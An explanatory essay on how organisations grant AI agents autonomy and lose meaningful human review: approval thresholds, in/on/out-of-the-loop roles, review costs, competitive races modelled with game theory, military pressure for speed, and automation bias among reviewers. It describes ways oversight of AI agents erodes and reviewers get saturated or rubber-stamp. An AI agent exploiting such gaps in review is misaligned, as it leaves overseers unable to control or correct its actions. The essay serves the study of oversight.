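# How organisations grant autonomy to AI agents and where human review is lost

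## Agents, delegated authority and human review

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal someone has set by taking actions through tools or accounts over many steps. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can search the web, run commands, change a database or make a payment, and it works out most of the steps itself. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and take over routine office work, and armed forces are bringing increasingly autonomous AI systems into their operations. Both must decide which actions the system may take alone and which a person must review first.

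There is no generally accepted definition of "agent", as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its guidance for organisations deploying agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide a usable test in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 prominent products. To qualify, a system had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle loosely worded instructions across different tasks. These criteria are fairly permissive, since a system that hands the critical choices back to its user can still meet them.

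### What an organisation hands over

Amazon's online shop for business software now lets customers authorise agents in advance to make certain purchases (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*). Shao gives the example of a product manager who tells an agent to build a company website. The site needs a login page, and many companies pay an outside supplier such as Okta for a sign-in service. Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president responsible for the shop, told Shao that nobody should have to approve the sign-in service. He thought the agent should be free to start a trial, and perhaps pay for a month, so that it can build a working prototype. Customers can still require a person to approve every purchase.

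Delegated authority is the set of actions an organisation lets an agent take without asking first. It is usually narrower than what the agent's tools make possible. For example, an agent may hold the company's payment details but still have to ask before using them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority. In the website case, only authority clearly passes to the agent. The company still owes the bill, and Yanchyshyn holds the buyer responsible for setting limits.

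How might a company write such limits down? *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains a compact rule for when an agent should stop and ask a person:

ask if *p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or cost > *B*

Here *p* is the estimated chance of success, *τ* is the lowest chance the organisation will accept, and *B* is the most the agent may spend without approval. *B* is one example of an approval threshold, the value or risk above which a person must approve an action. The agent must stop if any one of the conditions is met.

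Suppose *B* is $50 and the sign-in service costs $40 a month. The price alone will not trigger a request. But the same guide lists purchases as irreversible actions, along with sending emails and deleting files. If every purchase is irreversible, every purchase goes to a person and the $50 limit has no effect. Yanchyshyn's single paid month makes sense only if the purchase counts as reversible because the company can cancel and lose little. The person who lists the irreversible actions may therefore have more say over which purchases are reviewed than the person who sets the spending limit.

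### In, on and out of the loop

Human review means that a person examines a proposed action and can refuse it before it takes effect. Engineers, lawyers and soldiers describe that person's position relative to a "loop", a term with a long history in the debate over autonomous weapons. DiNapoli (2026) recalls in *The End of the Loop* that Human Rights Watch used the term "human-in-the-loop weapons" in 2012 for robots that select targets and use force only on a human command.

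With a person in the loop, the agent picks a service, prepares the order and stops. The product manager receives a request and must approve it before any money is spent, so the work is delayed if the manager is on leave.

With a person on the loop, the agent places the order and carries on while the manager watches and can stop it. If the manager is on leave, no one is watching, and the system only handles sign-in.

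When no one reviews a purchase first, the agent completes it before anyone can stop it. Someone in the finance department may notice the charge at the end of the month.

These arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person does nothing. With a person in the loop, the agent does not act; with a person on the loop, it goes ahead. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the first person a gate and the second a switch. They note that an influential older scale of automation has only one step between a computer that acts if the human approves and one that gives the human a limited time to veto. A company takes that step when it replaces an "approve" button with a ten-minute window to object, though the change may look like a small convenience on the screen.

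To be on the loop, a person also needs a working way to stop the agent. Without one, they are out of the loop even if they can watch what it does. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products they examined, but found none for four products that run autonomously.

Baum and Laux use "on the loop" more widely than this. They include people who audit decisions afterwards and people who set limits beforehand, because both can shape later decisions. Neither can stop the purchase now under way, so both are out of the loop for that purchase. A person's position also depends on the decision in question, so saying "there is a human in the loop" means little unless the decision is specified. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that prompts its driver to confirm lane changes, lets the driver override its choice of route, and brakes in an emergency faster than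 anyone could intervene. Similarly, the product manager might approve each payment, loosely monitor the page design, and know nothing of how the agent has configured password recovery.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents as a whole on five levels, defined by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and tasks with the agent, while a consultant gives advice and preferences to an agent that takes the lead. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to products on the market at the end of 2025. Chat assistants were mostly at the lower three levels and browser agents at the top two. ChatGPT Agent,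 for instance, required the user's approval at checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser went ahead once it had its instructions.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a simple one run unattended. Better models therefore do not remove human review by themselves, because somebody still chooses the level of autonomy or accepts the one the supplier chose.

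### What a review needs in order to work

A person can be assigned to review an agent's actions and still be unable to do it effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. In practice, someone approving an agent's actions needs relevant information, enough time, competence, and a real power to refuse.

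An approval request that shows only a supplier's name and a price of $40 leaves out most of the information that matters, such as which customer data the supplier will hold and what else the agent considered. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that an approver has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan, current state and earlier actions, and that current interfaces do not help approvers remember all this.

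Adam Markowitz, head of the compliance company Drata, told Shao that one security review can mean checking a supplier against 50 to 60 requirements, and that doing this by hand has taken weeks of correspondence. A manager who approves the request between two meetings has time to review the price but not the supplier's security.

Yanchyshyn remarked that the product manager may not know which sign-in service to choose, and offered this as a reason to drop the approval. It is at least as good a reason to send the request to someone who does know. Shao notes that a company can let an agent buy a tool and still require its IT team to check how the supplier handles company data.

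Reviewers can have formal power to refuse an output but be unable to use it effectively. Sterz and colleagues write of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that routinely ignores the reviewer's objections. They also note that reviewers who must file a report each time they override the system may let a doubtful output stand if they fear that they cannot explain themselves well. The product manager has a different conflict, wanting the website finished while also being responsible for delaying it if necessary.

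According to Sterz and colleagues, power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation that appoints an approver who lacks them has someone to blame after an accident, but no working review.

Regulators have begun to write similar conditions into guidance. In March 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, published draft guidance on decisions that software makes about people. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the draft expects more than a "token gesture" from a human decision-maker. That person should look at the decision while it can still change, be able to alter it, have the training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account.

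### Four ways review is lost

An organisation or a legislature can repeal the rule that required human review. The UK generally prohibited wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects until 5 February 2026, when more permissive rules with safeguards took effect, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

A default setting can change without any change to the written rules. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, required approval of actions by default when Staufer and colleagues examined it. An update that reversed this default would end review for every customer who had left the setting unchanged.

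Review can also continue without changing what anyone decides. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes a case without AI, drawn from ProPublica's 2025 reporting, in which Microsoft employed "digital escorts" in the United States to enter code changes for engineers in China, and the escorts often did not understand what they were entering. When people review an AI's work, they are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it.

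Finally, the decisive choice can move to an earlier stage that nobody reviews. A bank employee may sign a loan refusal that a credit score has already determined, and the EU's Court of Justice has held, in a case that Baum and Laux cite, that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision. The same can happen with the website. By the time the manager sees a request for $40, the agent may have rejected the other suppliers and built the login page around the one it chose.

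This last route is the hardest to judge, because some people think human control belongs at the earlier stage. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, observe that as military systems gain autonomy, human authority matters more in their design, programming and authorisation than at the moment of action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, treating this as a form of oversight in its own right, in which a person specifies rules, constraints and conditions for escalation before the agent starts. The ICO takes a stricter view in its draft guidance. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator does not accept that designing a system amounts to human involvement in its decisions, since the design precedes any real case and cannot directly influence a particular outcome. Good rules set in advance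 may prevent more harm than a tired approver does, but they cannot replace human review of cases that nobody foresaw when writing them.

Organisations do not always notice when they have lost human review. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes its conclusion that many employers with automated recruitment were probably relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement, and did not realise it.

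### How authority grows by small steps

An agent's authority varies with the type of action, the amount of money involved, how long the permission lasts, whether anyone can undo the result, and how many agents hold it. Designers can set limits on each. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a scheme in which permissions start and expire automatically at set times and can be revoked early. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds conditions, such as allowing the agent to act only within the EU, and limits how many times one agent may pass its authority on to another.

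Tomašev and colleagues warn that when agents pass authority along a chain, a slight misreading of the original intent can spread far down it, because each agent carries out any request that does not break a hard rule.

In the earlier example of the company with a $50 limit on each purchase, the agent subscribes to the sign-in service at $40 a month, which is within its authority. The prototype goes well, so the manager lets the permission run for a year, and the commitment becomes $480. Nine other teams copy the set-up, and the ten agents now spend $4,800 a year. Meanwhile, customers have opened accounts through the service, so cancelling, which was easy in the first month, would now mean moving all of them to another supplier. The type of action and the approval threshold have not changed since the first day. No purchase has gone to a person, although nobody proposed taking people out of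 the process. However carefully the company chose the $50 threshold, it limits neither how long the permission lasts nor how much the agents spend in total. An expiry date would have made somebody review the arrangement after the first month, and a ceiling on the agents' combined spending would also have prompted a review.

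## How competition and the cost of waiting favour delegation

The ten agents in the website example escaped review because nobody had limited their combined spending. Organisations also give up review knowingly, because reviewers cost money, waiting for them delays the agents' work, and a competitor may already have stopped waiting for review.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day that a person must approve, and each approval takes two minutes. The approvals take about 333 hours a day, so the company needs about 42 reviewers working eight hours each. Without any breaks, they could review 10,080 actions a day, which leaves almost no slack.

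If the agents start to take ten times as many actions, or 100,000 a day, the company needs about 417 reviewers to spend two minutes on each. If it keeps its current 42, it can review one action in ten, cut each review to 12 seconds, or limit the agents to 10,000 actions a day, which leaves the agents idle most of the time. It can also combine these measures.

Waiting for approval can cost more than the reviewers' labour. An agent that needs fifty approvals, one after another, takes up 100 minutes of a reviewer's time at two minutes each. If the reviewer answers an average of fifteen minutes after each request, the agent waits twelve and a half hours. Amazon gives speed as its reason for letting agents buy software. The legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work autonomously.

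A company may drop review for these reasons even if it has no competitors. At $60 an hour, 10,000 two-minute reviews cost $20,000 a day. If one action in a thousand is harmful and reviewers catch half of those, they stop five harmful actions a day, at a cost of $4,000 for each one stopped. Ending review therefore saves the company money if a typical harmful action costs it $500, but not if it costs $100,000. This calculation counts only the losses the company itself bears. It is also unreliable for rare disasters, because a company that has never had one will probably leave it out of the average.

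*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen or narrow this gap, and an organisation with enough reviewers may still forgo oversight because of its cost or through negligence. Not every action needs the same attention. If 95 per cent of the 100,000 actions are harmless and easy to undo, the remaining 5,000 need only about 21 reviewers. The company then depends on whoever sorts the actions, because reviewers never see a dangerous action that has been sorted as harmless.

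*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The company approached the target in the tenth month, by which time it attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before, and more and more reviewers approved changes without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. Yet developers did not reverse or repair a larger share of the changes afterwards. The company had placed no limits on spending on AI tools, so the paper treats its productivity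 gains as an upper bound for the industry.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports how often pull requests were reviewed in the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI, though this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", whose work shows the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agentic tools came into use, so part of the difference predates the agents.

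Teams may turn to automated review because they already have too much to read. The interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest this, although its survey data cannot establish cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist unnoticed long before any particular failure.

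### When a rival drops review

One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI, explained the pressure to use AI: "we will be behind, because others are using AI tools". A simple game shows how this worry can affect human review. Two companies sell the same service, and each decides whether a person must approve its agents' actions. The numbers are profits, with company A's first.

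| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A drops review** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B keeps human review, company A earns 3 by keeping it and 5 by dropping it. If B drops review, A earns 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A therefore earns more by dropping review in both cases, and so does B, which faces the same payoffs. Both drop review and earn 2 each, when they would have earned 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to keep review does not help, since each company gains by breaking it whatever the other does.

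Suppose a regulator takes 3 from any company that drops review. A company that drops it alone then earns 2, less than the 3 it would earn by keeping it. If both drop it, each ends up with −1, and either would do better by keeping review and earning 1. Both therefore keep review and earn 3. Any penalty above 2 has this effect, but with a penalty between 1 and 2, one company can still profit by dropping review while the other keeps it. These figures assume that the regulator catches every offender. If it catches one in four, the fine must be 12 to take 3 on average.

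The cost of a company's own mistakes can have the same effect as a fine. If unreviewed errors cost the company 3 on average, it keeps review without any regulator, but if it bears only 0.5 of that loss and its customers bear the rest, it drops review. Much of the disagreement about competition and delegation is about how large a loss the company itself bears.

Repeated play gives the companies another reason for restraint. Suppose each keeps review for as long as the other does, and drops it permanently after one breach. The company that breaks ranks earns 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of a steady 3. Let *δ* be the weight it gives each round relative to the one before. Restraint pays if

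3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

which means that *δ* must be at least 2/3. A company that expects to be either dominant or bankrupt within a year may care less about the future than that.

Restraint also requires each company to know what the other is doing. If the rival needs two rounds to discover the breach, the offender earns 5 twice and the required *δ* rises to about 0.82. Outsiders can rarely observe a company's internal reviews, and a 12-second approval may look the same in the records as a two-minute one. A company that wrongly believes its rival has dropped review also has reason to drop its own. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gives a similar warning about states, denying that an AI arms race exists but holding that belief in one may lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

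*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) extends the dilemma to many firms deciding whether to replace workers with AI. Each firm that automates saves on wages but reduces the spending all the firms depend on. With *N* firms in the market, it bears only 1/*N* of that loss. If there are enough firms and nothing else slows automation, each does best to automate fully whatever the others do. When the lost demand exceeds the wage savings, all the firms end up with lower profits, and a non-binding agreement cannot prevent this. The model does not include harm from unreviewed mistakes, but a firm that replaces its human reviewers with AI saves their wages in the same way.

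### Races and selection

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

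Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. However, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The teams choose complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*, the enmity between teams multiplied by the number of teams. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level *s* of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams and the same values of *μ* and *e*, the chance is 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety.

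More information makes this race more dangerous. If the same two hostile teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and so does a leading team that knows a rival is close behind. Better information helped in the repeated game because players learned whether a rival had kept its safeguards and could respond to a breach. In this race, they learn how strong the rival is instead.

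Armstrong and colleagues also describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others until none gains by going further. The teams in their model risk a disaster that would hurt the winner as much as anyone, but they are competing for a prize that only one can win. A company that reviews its agents' purchases can come second and stay in business, so it is less tempted to skip the review. The danger also shrinks as *μ*, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, grows.

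*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a similar game in pairs, as companies competing to develop a technology. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payment. Players who won or tied the race could still lose all their earnings from it. This risk rose with the number of times they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

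The results did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, or that players' attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The rival's last move predicted those choices better. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by 80 to 90 per cent. Players who had fallen behind were also more inclined to choose Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These findings came from exploratory analysis after the main predictions had failed. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more careful people would be without one.

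Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated how successful strategies would spread through a population. With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players who always chose Unsafe did best. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it was to start with Safe and then copy. A large enough private loss therefore restrained players in the simulation, although the participants hardly distinguished 60 from 90 per cent.

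Competition might remove review even if nobody makes calculations like these. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will act on AI systems because they vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. In his scenario, people at first check the AI's output carefully. After months or years in which it needs no correction, companies remove oversight "in the name of efficiency", and any that keep it lose out to their competitors.

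Suppose companies that keep human review do half of an industry's business and grow by 10 per cent a year, while companies without it grow by 20 per cent. After ten years, the share of business subject to review would fall from 50 to about 30 per cent, even though no company had changed its policy. The trend would reverse if unreviewed mistakes reduced the second group's annual growth by more than ten percentage points.

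Hendrycks takes his evidence from the history of AI design. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero later learned to play better by playing against itself, but its decisions are much harder to understand. Developers have given up transparency for performance. This is weaker evidence that they will give up human review, because a company can still require a person to approve what an opaque system proposes.

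*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies the argument to war. As AI speeds up combat, people struggle to keep pace, so armed forces hand more decisions to AI, which speeds up combat further. In the paper's most extreme example, military leaders accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction because the alternative is a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Even if taking that risk guaranteed victory, it would make sense only to someone who considered extinction less than about ten times as bad as defeat. Leaders who see a war as a struggle for survival may come close to that view, much like the most hostile teams in *Racing to the Precipice*.

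### The military argument for speed

Long before modern AI, armed forces faced more decisions than people could review. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on ships, can shoot down incoming missiles. If there are too many for the crew to handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that selects and hits them automatically. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, gave this example in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He said that about 40 armed forces had used autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

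Military planners often divide a decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. According to the opinion piece in The Cipher Brief that described Microsoft's digital escorts, AI can shorten the first two steps to almost nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An adversary that removes this person could act far faster.

The piece supports this with figures from computer security. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. The average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. If a person needs four hours to review a proposed repair, the delay hardly mattered in 2021 but now takes up at least a sixth of the average time available. If the average falls to an hour, as the tracker projected for later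 in 2026, a repair that waits for this review will usually arrive after the first attack.

The piece limits its argument to decisions where speed determines the outcome, and supports keeping people in charge of most planning, logistics and intelligence analysis. It also concedes that the evidence needed to trust most autonomous military systems does not yet exist. A faster decision is useful only if it is good enough, because an agent that instantly installs a faulty repair may shut down the network it was meant to protect.

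Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, also expects decision speed to be decisive. She proposes moving people between in-the-loop and on-the-loop roles as the pace of fighting and the risk of escalation change. Commanders could then approve the decisions most likely to widen a war and only supervise the faster exchanges. But a force would have the strongest reason to reduce review when it was under attack, and it would then have the least time to consider the consequences.

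The US government has adopted much of this reasoning. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He wanted the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to report how quickly they deployed new systems. The strategy rewards officials for speed, though it does not order anyone to remove human review.

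### Why unreliable agents might hold delegation back

Horowitz thinks the pressures of war encourage caution about weapons. Unreliable or unsafe weapons "by definition don't work well", he told Schneider, and soldiers whose lives depend on them have a strong incentive to get them right. He applies the argument to nuclear weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Armed forces test their systems strictly and want full control over weapons that can cause mass destruction, while political leaders want to control escalation themselves. Faster machines may also help human review, because detecting a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to decide whether the warning is real.

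Armed forces can also adopt useful technology too slowly. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature at the start of the American Civil War, but leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loaders, and their army probably fought worse as a result. Horowitz says people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. He thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm is high enough for armed forces to deploy a system that still has serious faults. He also suggests that states less confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, such as North Korea or Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. This resembles the experimental finding that players who fell behind took more risks.

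Armed forces have good reason to hesitate before delegating to current AI. GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) judges agentic and generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons because such systems are unpredictable and cannot reliably check their own work. It recommends rigorous testing rather than an outright ban.

A business that supplies an agent can lose customers if the agent makes expensive mistakes, and the company that deploys it may have to pay for the harm. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, the columnist Joey Gagnard tells military buyers to reject agents whose reasoning is difficult to audit. He expects "the algorithm made a choice" to be a weak legal defence after an accident. But he also warns that if superiors punish a commander who ignored an AI system's advice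 and was then defeated, others will learn to follow the system blindly. Liability can therefore strengthen or weaken review, depending on whether people fear more blame for approving a mistake or for overruling a machine that was right.

The penalty for an unsafe product can also come too late. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and build in 25 months while facing competition from imported cars. Its fuel tank could explode in a rear collision, and a jury held Ford liable only after people had died. Boeing, under pressure from Airbus, introduced flight-control software without adequate testing or pilot training, and 346 people died in two crashes. Both companies stood to lose a great deal from such failures. The risk of loss restrains delegation best when the harm is quick, visible and falls on whoever chose to delegate, as it does for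 a soldier whose own weapon misfires.

The reliability argument also grows weaker as agents improve. In the earlier calculation, review cost $4,000 for each harmful action it stopped. If the agents make a tenth as many harmful mistakes, that cost rises to $40,000, and a company that wants a dependable system has less reason to pay for review. Horowitz accepts a version of this for weapons. He told Schneider that an autonomous weapon seems like the better weapon if it hits its target more accurately than a tired 18-year-old, provided that people remain responsible for using it. His argument is a reason to expect fewer unreliable weapons, but not to expect that a person will approve every strike.

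President Trump has ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Horowitz said this did not greatly concern him because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. But he did not rely on incentives alone, and also favoured legislation to keep people central to decisions about the use of force. He told Schneider that he worries more about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust its advice too much. The procedures, training and incentives that make soldiers careful may not apply to these leaders.

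### Evidence that would separate the two views

If reliability mainly determines how much authority organisations delegate, we should expect them to reduce review after tests show that their agents make fewer mistakes, and to restore it after serious accidents. If competition matters more, we should expect them to cut review when a rival speeds up or a deadline approaches, even if the error rate has not changed, and to hesitate to restore it after an accident unless their rivals do the same.

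The software company that He and colleagues studied is consistent with either account. Its rate of reversed changes stayed flat as automated review spread, as one would expect if human reviewers had been catching few serious faults. But the shift to automated review followed a target for output, and there may be faults that nobody has noticed yet.

Researchers could learn more by following the same agent in many organisations and recording how much review it gets, its error rate, the pressure from rivals and who pays for harm. They could then see which of the last three changes before review declines. They could also compare a country that introduces a new liability law with a similar neighbour that does not. If companies in the first country keep more review only after the law makes them pay for harm to others, their own losses were not enough to restrain them before.

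For armed forces, the 30-day target in the January strategy offers a more direct test of Horowitz's claim. If he is right, officials will hold back a model that fails its tests even if that means missing the deadline. Records of which requirements the monthly board waives, and which systems officials delay or withdraw after testing, would show whether they do.

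## Why required human review becomes a formality

An organisation can keep requiring human approval of an agent's actions, pay people to review them, and still end up with nominal review, meaning reviews that happen but no longer change decisions. Psychologists studying people who supervised industrial plants and aircraft described most of the causes long before language models existed.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers automate a process because the machine controls it better than a person can, and then ask a person to check the machine's work. If the computer takes more into account than the operator, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". She also doubted that making operators keep a log would ensure they paid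 attention to the dials, because a person can copy down a number without taking it in.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments that followed. It distinguishes complacency, in which people stop checking a machine because other tasks compete for their attention, from automation bias, which includes overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone does not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias.

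*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a classic experiment in which volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all of the failures. This suggests that a product manager who approves an agent's purchases between meetings may miss errors they would catch if reviewing were their only task.

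### Repetition and rare errors

People also respond less to a request the more often they see it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians who were shown software reminders during patient visits. With each additional reminder in a visit, the clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept one. Acceptance fell by a further 10 per cent for every rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Clinicians clear a reminder by dismissing it, but people supervising a software agent clear a permission prompt (the agent's request to take an action) by approving it, so the same habit lets the action through.

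Rare errors are hard to find even for someone who is trying. Bainbridge cites laboratory work from 1950 showing that highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff search baggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did.

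Suppose an agent submits 1,000 proposals for review and 2 are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 998, or 99.8 per cent. A reviewer who reads nothing approves 100 per cent, and one who catches only one of the harmful proposals approves 99.9 per cent. The approval rate hardly distinguishes the three, and a high rate does not prove carelessness. A reviewer who refused 5 per cent of the proposals would be wrong about at least 48 of the 50 refusals. To find out who is paying attention, the company has to know which proposals were harmful, for instance by planting some itself.

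Reviewers do not know how well they are doing either. At two minutes each, a reviewer gets through about 240 proposals a day, or 5,000 a month, and 10 of those are harmful. Suppose the company eventually traces one in ten harmful approvals back to the reviewer. Someone who approves everything then hears about one mistake a month on average, and someone who catches half of the harmful proposals hears about one every two months. Over six months, the first reviewer hears about six mistakes on average and the second hears about three. But about one time in five, the more careful reviewer would, by chance, hear about at least as many mistakes as the other.

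Reviewers hear about mistaken refusals much sooner than mistaken approvals. If the product manager turns down a good sign-in service, the engineers will probably complain the same afternoon. A reviewer who learns only from complaints will therefore learn to approve.

In health insurance, a reviewer's quick answer may be a refusal, and patients appeal so rarely that the reviewer gets little feedback. According to PBS, US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2 per cent of them, or two in every 1,000.

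### Following the machine's answer

Even an attentive reviewer may defer to a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent, so experience helped a good deal, but they still misjudged more than half of the images with wrong suggestions.

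Language models, which support their suggestions with fluent explanations, have the same effect on doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with chatbot advice they could ignore. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for those given unaltered advice. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to assess its output critically. The sample is small, but the result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training.

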